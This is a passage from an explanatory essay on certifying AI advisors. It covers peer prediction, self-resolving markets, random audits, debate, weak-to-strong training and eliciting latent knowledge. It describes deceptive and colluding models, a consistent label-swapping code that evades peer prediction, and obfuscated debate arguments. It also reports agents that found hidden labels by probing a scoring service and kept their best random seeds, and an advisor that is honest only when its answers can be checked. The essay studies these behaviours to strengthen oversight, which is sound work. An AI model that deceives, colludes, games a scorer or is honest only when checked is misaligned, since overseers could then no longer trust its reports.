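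Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues that showed this weakness in practice. Online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than workers on a fixed wage. The game made cheating unusually easy, and the fixed wage had an advantage because honesty took no effort. However, an AI system can also play many rounds in training.

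### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the idea to written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after reading it. The second participant, the "source", earns

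ln P(peer's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(peer's answer)

This is a log-score comparison like those in earlier sections, but it uses a peer's answer in place of the outcome. The reference predictor is the expert's forecast without the source's help, and the source's score is the information the source adds.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as participants and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. Asking a model to grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader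 had 7 billion parameters.

The paper measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and participants with 2 to 27 billion. A model grading answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Surprisingly, peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the expert and the participants grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

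The paper's explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. The knowledge therefore comes from the other participants. Only the expert is weak in this form of weak supervision, because the method still needs capable peers whose answers are mostly honest.

The trend is also uneven. In a separate comparison between honest and deceptive versions of the same model, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version higher on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions, which is below chance, when the participants had 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.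 Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it requires some ground truth, and the choice may not carry over to questions without it.

The paper proves that no participant gains by lying if all the others are honest and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate. A second theorem relaxes the shared-beliefs requirement if the pool of models is large and varied. For a question with four possible answers, if both of the theorem's measures of variation equal 1, its formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller pools may work, as the experiment with four participants suggests.

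Neither theorem covers collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. The deceptive participants were told to deceive but did not coordinate their lies, so the experiments provide little evidence about models that plan together. A consistent code would be particularly hard to detect, because if every participant swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict each other exactly as well as before, and the expert could learn the code from the earlier answers in its prompt.

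Peer prediction can reward an advisor for knowing more than its peers about something they also know about. The proof shows that when everyone is honest, a participant's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and its peers' answers, meaning how much one reveals about the other on average. In the example of the closed plants, a system with an 80% reliable clue would score 0.066 nats for each peer like itself. An advisor that always knew whether a plant was flawed would score 0.193 nats for each of the same peers, because the truth predicts a peer's clue better than another noisy clue does.

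Suppose there is a second kind of flaw that only the advisor can detect. The peers' answers do not depend on it, so describing it does not raise the advisor's score. If the advisor has to answer with a single word, reporting the flaw lowers its score, because calling a plant flawed will mislead the expert about peers who think it is sound. The score therefore gives no credit for knowledge that only the advisor has, which is what the overseer most wants to certify.

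### Letting a later forecast decide

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve this by letting other forecasters learn from the advisor's report:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then gives its own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Each earlier forecaster earns the improvement in log score that it made over the previous forecast.
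4. The last few forecasters before the close receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose the current forecast is 50%, the advisor changes it to 70%, and the market closes at 90%. The advisor earns 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.25. If the market had returned to 50%, the advisor would have lost 0.09.

Unlike a separate panel, the final forecaster has seen the advisor's report and can use it, so the advisor can be rewarded for private evidence. But this also gives the advisor a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the advisor believes the chance is 80% and nobody else has any evidence. If later forecasters simply believe the advisor, an honest report moves the market from 50% to 80% and earns 0.19, while a report of 95% moves it to 95% and earns 0.49.

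The remedy is to have enough forecasters with their own evidence report after the advisor and before the market closes. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the advisor's influence then becomes negligible and honesty becomes its best strategy if the others are honest too. Their formula also gives the number of forecasters needed to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of the advisor's own belief, whatever the advisor reports. That number is 21 if each forecaster has an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, and 149 if the clues are right only 60% of the time.

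The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, and that every forecaster has some minimum amount of evidence. Under these assumptions, with enough forecasters, the final forecast is close to the truth even without the advisor. The market can therefore reward an advisor for knowing early what the others could eventually work out together. If only the advisor has evidence, the last assumption fails and the advisor can again increase its reward by exaggerating.

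Label-swapping is also possible here. The authors acknowledge an equilibrium in which all the forecasters reverse their reports, although they consider it less plausible than honesty. The market deters laziness better, because forecasters who all repeat the current forecast earn nothing. The authors had not yet tested the market with real forecasters, and called such tests the most important next step.

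### Checking a few answers

Often an outcome stays unknown only because nobody will pay to find it out. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. The regulator could therefore collect all the labels and then dismantle a few randomly chosen plants to check them.

The test requires dismantling only plants on which the advisor and the reference predictor disagree. If the advisor is right 90% of the time and the reference predictor 60%, with independent mistakes, they disagree at 420 of the 1,000 plants, and the advisor is right at 360 of those. Each dismantled plant then provides an average of 0.28 nats of evidence that the advisor is right more often, so about 11 plants are enough to reach 20 to 1. The test itself would not have to assume that the mistakes were independent.

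No one can observe whether a different policy would have prevented a particular accident, however much money an overseer spends. For questions like that, the overseer has to accept one of the assumptions above, test the advisor on related questions whose outcomes can be observed, or examine the advisor's reasons, as in a debate.

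## How comparative testing relates to scalable oversight

The main proposals for scalable oversight also measure an AI system against something weaker, but most of them do not wait for events to show who was right. They differ in what they use as the reference predictor and as the outcome:

| Proposal | Reference predictor | In place of the outcome | What a comparative test could add |
|---|---|---|---|
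| Debate | The other debater, or the judge without help | The judge's verdict | A check on whether judges do better after hearing a debate |
| Weak-to-strong training | The weak supervisor | Correct labels, available only in experiments | A way to confirm the lead from a few labels |
| Sandwiching | The overseer working alone | An expert's answer | Questions too hard for experts, which time will settle |
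| Training on resolved events | The model before training | The event itself | A stronger reference predictor |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A model that reports what a person would conclude | Nothing | Evidence that the reports go beyond what people could infer |

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program and a second AI that claims the change has a bug. After a few exchanges, the dispute comes down to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

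A dishonest debater can defeat this process with an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose the debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the claim is false. But the dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. To identify the false claim, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

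Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the opponent answer with probabilities:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim.
4. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses it otherwise. Later estimates determine the error in the early rounds, and human judgement determines it in the last round.

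In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being empty. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it cannot profit from a flaw that it cannot find either.

The estimator therefore wins without locating the flaw, much as an uninformed forecaster passes a calibration test by leaving the tester no error to find. This is a defect in a calibration test, but here it protects the judge, because the prover's claim is what is being tested. The proof uses Dwork and colleagues' outcome indistinguishability to build, with limited extra computation, probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth.

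The drawback is that the prover sometimes loses when its claim is true. If a claim depends on most of 99 studies supporting it and exactly 50 do, one mistake among those 50 would overturn it, so an estimator that slightly doubts each study can reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims have small effects on the conclusion.

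*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the opponent's task to either objecting that the argument is too fragile or picking a subclaim to dispute. Suppose the first debater says that 66 of the 99 studies support its claim. If a majority do not, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so picking one of the 66 at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If each study rests on 99 further claims of the same kind, and so on for three levels, one run of the debate ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 190 runs would catch the lie 95% of the time, although there are nearly a million claims at the bottom level.

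This protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator's winning strategy depends on which prover it faces and works only on average across questions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but not information about how they reach them.

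### Do judges do better after a debate?

These guarantees assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Researchers can test how debate affects real judges by comparing a judge's answer after the debate with a reference predictor, the same judge's answer before it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

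Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In a consultancy, where one AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

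The choice of reference predictor matters here too. The judges were clearly more accurate after the debate than before it, but their earlier views were less accurate than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges answering correctly after the debate, and coin-tossing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when debate would help. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs. A single critique was about as useful as a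 longer exchange.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before deployment. The first test is a comparative test in which the critic is the advisor and the judge is the reference predictor, but it needs problems with known answers. The study's five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

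Debate can also supply a training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how the judge assigns rewards. But they cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge.

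### Honest debaters and informed forecasters

Debate assumes an honest debater, just as Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem assumes an informed forecaster. The papers on debate compare it with interactive proofs and games, not with expert testing.

An informed forecaster wins because events it cannot influence, such as the weather, tend to follow its probabilities, whereas an honest debater wins only if the judge recognises the truth when the argument reaches a simple enough point.

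The honest debater also has to know the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that experimenters often assign one debater the correct answer and assume that this debater will have the advantage. A debater with the wrong answer may sincerely believe it and argue just as well. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim that its argument could lead to.

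Comparative testing and debate both pick a winner even when neither participant is informed, the first through a likelihood ratio and the second through a verdict. But the overseer can compare the recorded forecasts with events, which may show that both forecasters were wrong. A debate on a question that nobody can check leaves no such evidence.

### When models make the same mistakes

Two AI systems might fail together because they learned from similar data. To measure this, we first need to allow for how often two accurate models agree by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time if their errors are independent. A common measure of shared error is

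(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each model is wrong on 10% of the questions, both are wrong on 8%, and they agree on 96%, this is 0.14 ÷ 0.18, or 0.78.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to use the models' probabilities and distinguish between different wrong answers. Across 130 language models, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

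They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy. These results cover multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, so they may not describe current systems exactly.

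Suppose two AI systems both wrongly believe that a certain valve almost never fails. In a debate about a plant with that valve, neither will raise the problem, and an AI judge with the same belief will not notice. Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction is vulnerable too if the peers share the belief.

In a forecasting test, both systems might give each of 1,000 such plants a 0.2% risk of an accident when the true risk is 2%. Comparing their forecasts would not reveal this shared error, but the outcomes would, because there would be about twenty accidents rather than the predicted two.

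Shared errors in forecasts are harder to measure than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) calculates errors by subtracting the outcome from the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes from this that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

However, subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts produces correlated errors even when the forecasters share no mistakes. If every event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters report 50% plus independent random errors of about ten percentage points, their errors by Spiro's measure have a correlation of about 0.96. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes.

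### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the reference predictor is also the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to label examples and trained larger models on those labels, as a stand-in for people supervising more capable AI. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

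The strong ceiling is the performance of the same large model when trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the strong ceiling. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student recovered about half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer.

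Every term in the formula requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people will not have these labels for tasks that only a superhuman model can do. In those cases, the overseer cannot calculate how much of the gap was recovered and may not notice a failure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that in 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the student did worse than its supervisor.

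An overseer who only wants to confirm that the student beats the supervisor needs few labels and no ceiling model. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the average supervisor was right 79.2% of the time, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%, so the student recovered 46% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If a student and a supervisor with these accuracies disagreed on 15% of yes-or-no cases, the student would have to be right in 61% of the disputes. At that rate, correct labels for about 120 randomly chosen disputes would be expected to give a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against the hypothesis that the two are equally good.

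A test for added information would also show whether the supervisor can still contribute anything. Goel and colleagues looked at cases where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong. The student got 42% of these right, so it had apparently learned things from the supervisor that the ceiling model had not learned. Students also gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

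### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments with an AI system that is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to match the experts with the AI's help, and researchers check their answers against the experts' answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this "sandwiching" approach on question-answering tasks in 2022.

Comparing an overseer who has AI help with the same overseer working alone is already a comparative test, but it tests the overseer and AI together rather than the AI by itself. Suppose the overseer is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI is right 85% of the time alone. The help makes the overseer more accurate, but the overseer would do better still by accepting every answer the AI gives. An experiment has to measure all three accuracies to show whether the overseer should consult the AI or defer to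 it.

Sandwiching also needs experts who know the answers. A forecasting test can check the advisor's answers against events instead, so it still works when the advisor is better than any expert. But the overseer has to wait for the events, and can only use questions that events will settle.

Once the advice affects decisions, nobody sees the results of the options that the overseer rejects. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* studies this problem with a government and an opposition that each want to look better informed. An observer sees both sides' choices, but only the results of the government's choices. A suitable scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run if both choose at the same time, but no such rule works in general if one side sees the other's choice first.

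Even under the successful tests, the government will choose actions that help it win the test. As a result, when there are two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more benefit than choosing at random, which achieves half the benefit of the best decisions. An overseer competing with an AI for control would have the same incentive, so comparing their forecasts is safer than comparing their decisions.

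### Training on resolved events

Events can also provide the training signal. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast news events that had already happened. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date and gave four forecasts for each question. A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles to decide what had happened. Training used the log score as the reward and GRPO without the division that distorts forecasts.

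There were 5,120 training questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The tests used forecast dates from February 2025 onwards, with 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 written by people on Metaculus. These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Median of seven forecasts from the same model | 0.239 | 0.248 |
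| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The improvement is large, but the reference predictors are weak. Before training, the model scored about the same as answering 50% every time. The paper does not compare the trained model with the Metaculus crowd or with a constant forecast. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", always forecasting 23% would have scored 0.177, slightly better than the trained model. Training also cut the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 22 to 10 percentage points, but a simple correction to the original forecasts might have achieved part of that.

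Training on past outcomes does not weaken the 5% limit on false certificates, as long as the test uses events that have not happened yet. The limit may not hold if the test results are used to guide training.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives an example from April 2026. Nine AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong training methods and could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. In five days they raised the share of the performance gap recovered from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. But agents also found hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose, and they tried many random seeds and kept the best. When one of the leading methods was applied to a production-scale model, the improvement was within the noise.

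Errors in deciding outcomes can let the less accurate forecaster win. Suppose 1% of plants have an accident but the news reports only half of them. A model trained on news reports will learn to forecast 0.5%, and in a test based on the same reports it will beat a reference predictor that correctly forecasts 1%. Turtel and colleagues argue that mistakes by the model that decides outcomes only add noise, because that model never sees the forecasts. This is true of random mistakes, but a forecaster can learn to predict systematic ones.

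### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose an AI system has worked out that a valve in a plant is cracked, but the inspection records look normal. A direct translator would report the crack, while a human simulator would say that the plant is safe. If inspectors graded the reports using only the records, they would prefer the simulator's.

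A comparative test can help with scalable oversight if its reference predictor is a panel of inspectors. A pure human simulator could at best match the inspectors' forecasts, so an advisor whose forecasts add information to theirs must be doing more than simulating them.

The advisor's reported forecasts set only a lower limit on what it knows. It could pass the test while reporting a 1.8% accident risk for a plant it was certain would have an accident next month.

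### From checked questions to unchecked ones

An overseer usually wants to rely on a certificate beyond the questions that earned it. The argument would go like this:

1. On checked questions, the advisor's forecasts contain information that the reference predictor lacks.
2. The unchecked questions call on the same knowledge and skill.
3. The advisor reports what it knows as truthfully on unchecked questions as on checked ones.
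4. So the advisor's answers to unchecked questions also contain information that the reference predictor lacks.

A comparative test supports only the first premise.

There is some evidence for the second. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on automatically generated questions, and it improved on questions written by people. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one claim helped judges with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe the benefit as transferring, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data do not support that conclusion.

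Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting true answers from a model on hard questions without labels for them. One method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on easy comparisons between numbers. The probe was then applied to computer commands, where it ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a large model, but only 67% of the time with a smaller one.

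None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable. Most lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The methods also assigned about the same confidence to political opinions as to mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed without labels.

The third premise is harder to support because forecasting records cannot test it. One advisor might always report truthfully, while another does so only when someone could check the answer. They would give identical forecasts on checked questions, so if the second can recognise the questions nobody will ever check, no track record will distinguish the two.

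The best reply is to choose the checks at random after the advisor has answered. If the advisor lied about hidden flaws at 50 of the 1,000 closed plants and the regulator dismantles 60 at random, the chance of missing every lie is about 4%. The advisor cannot be honest on only the checked questions, because it does not know which they will be. Random checks therefore support the second and third premises for the plants that the regulator leaves standing.

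Random checks work only if the regulator could have checked any of the questions. They don't protect against false answers about whether a different safety policy would have prevented an accident, because the advisor can tell that nobody will ever find out. Answering such questions untruthfully would not reduce the model's reward. A model trained to be accurate on thousands of varied questions may still learn to report truthfully in general, since a separate policy for uncheckable questions would be more complicated and earn no extra reward. The case for trusting such an advisor therefore has to rest on its training and on what researchers can learn about its internal workings.

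Debate can examine the reasons for an answer that nobody can check, but it still depends on the third premise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that arguments that success in debate implies honesty need further assumptions about training and deployment. It adds that even an honest debater might use the transcript to disclose information it should have kept private.
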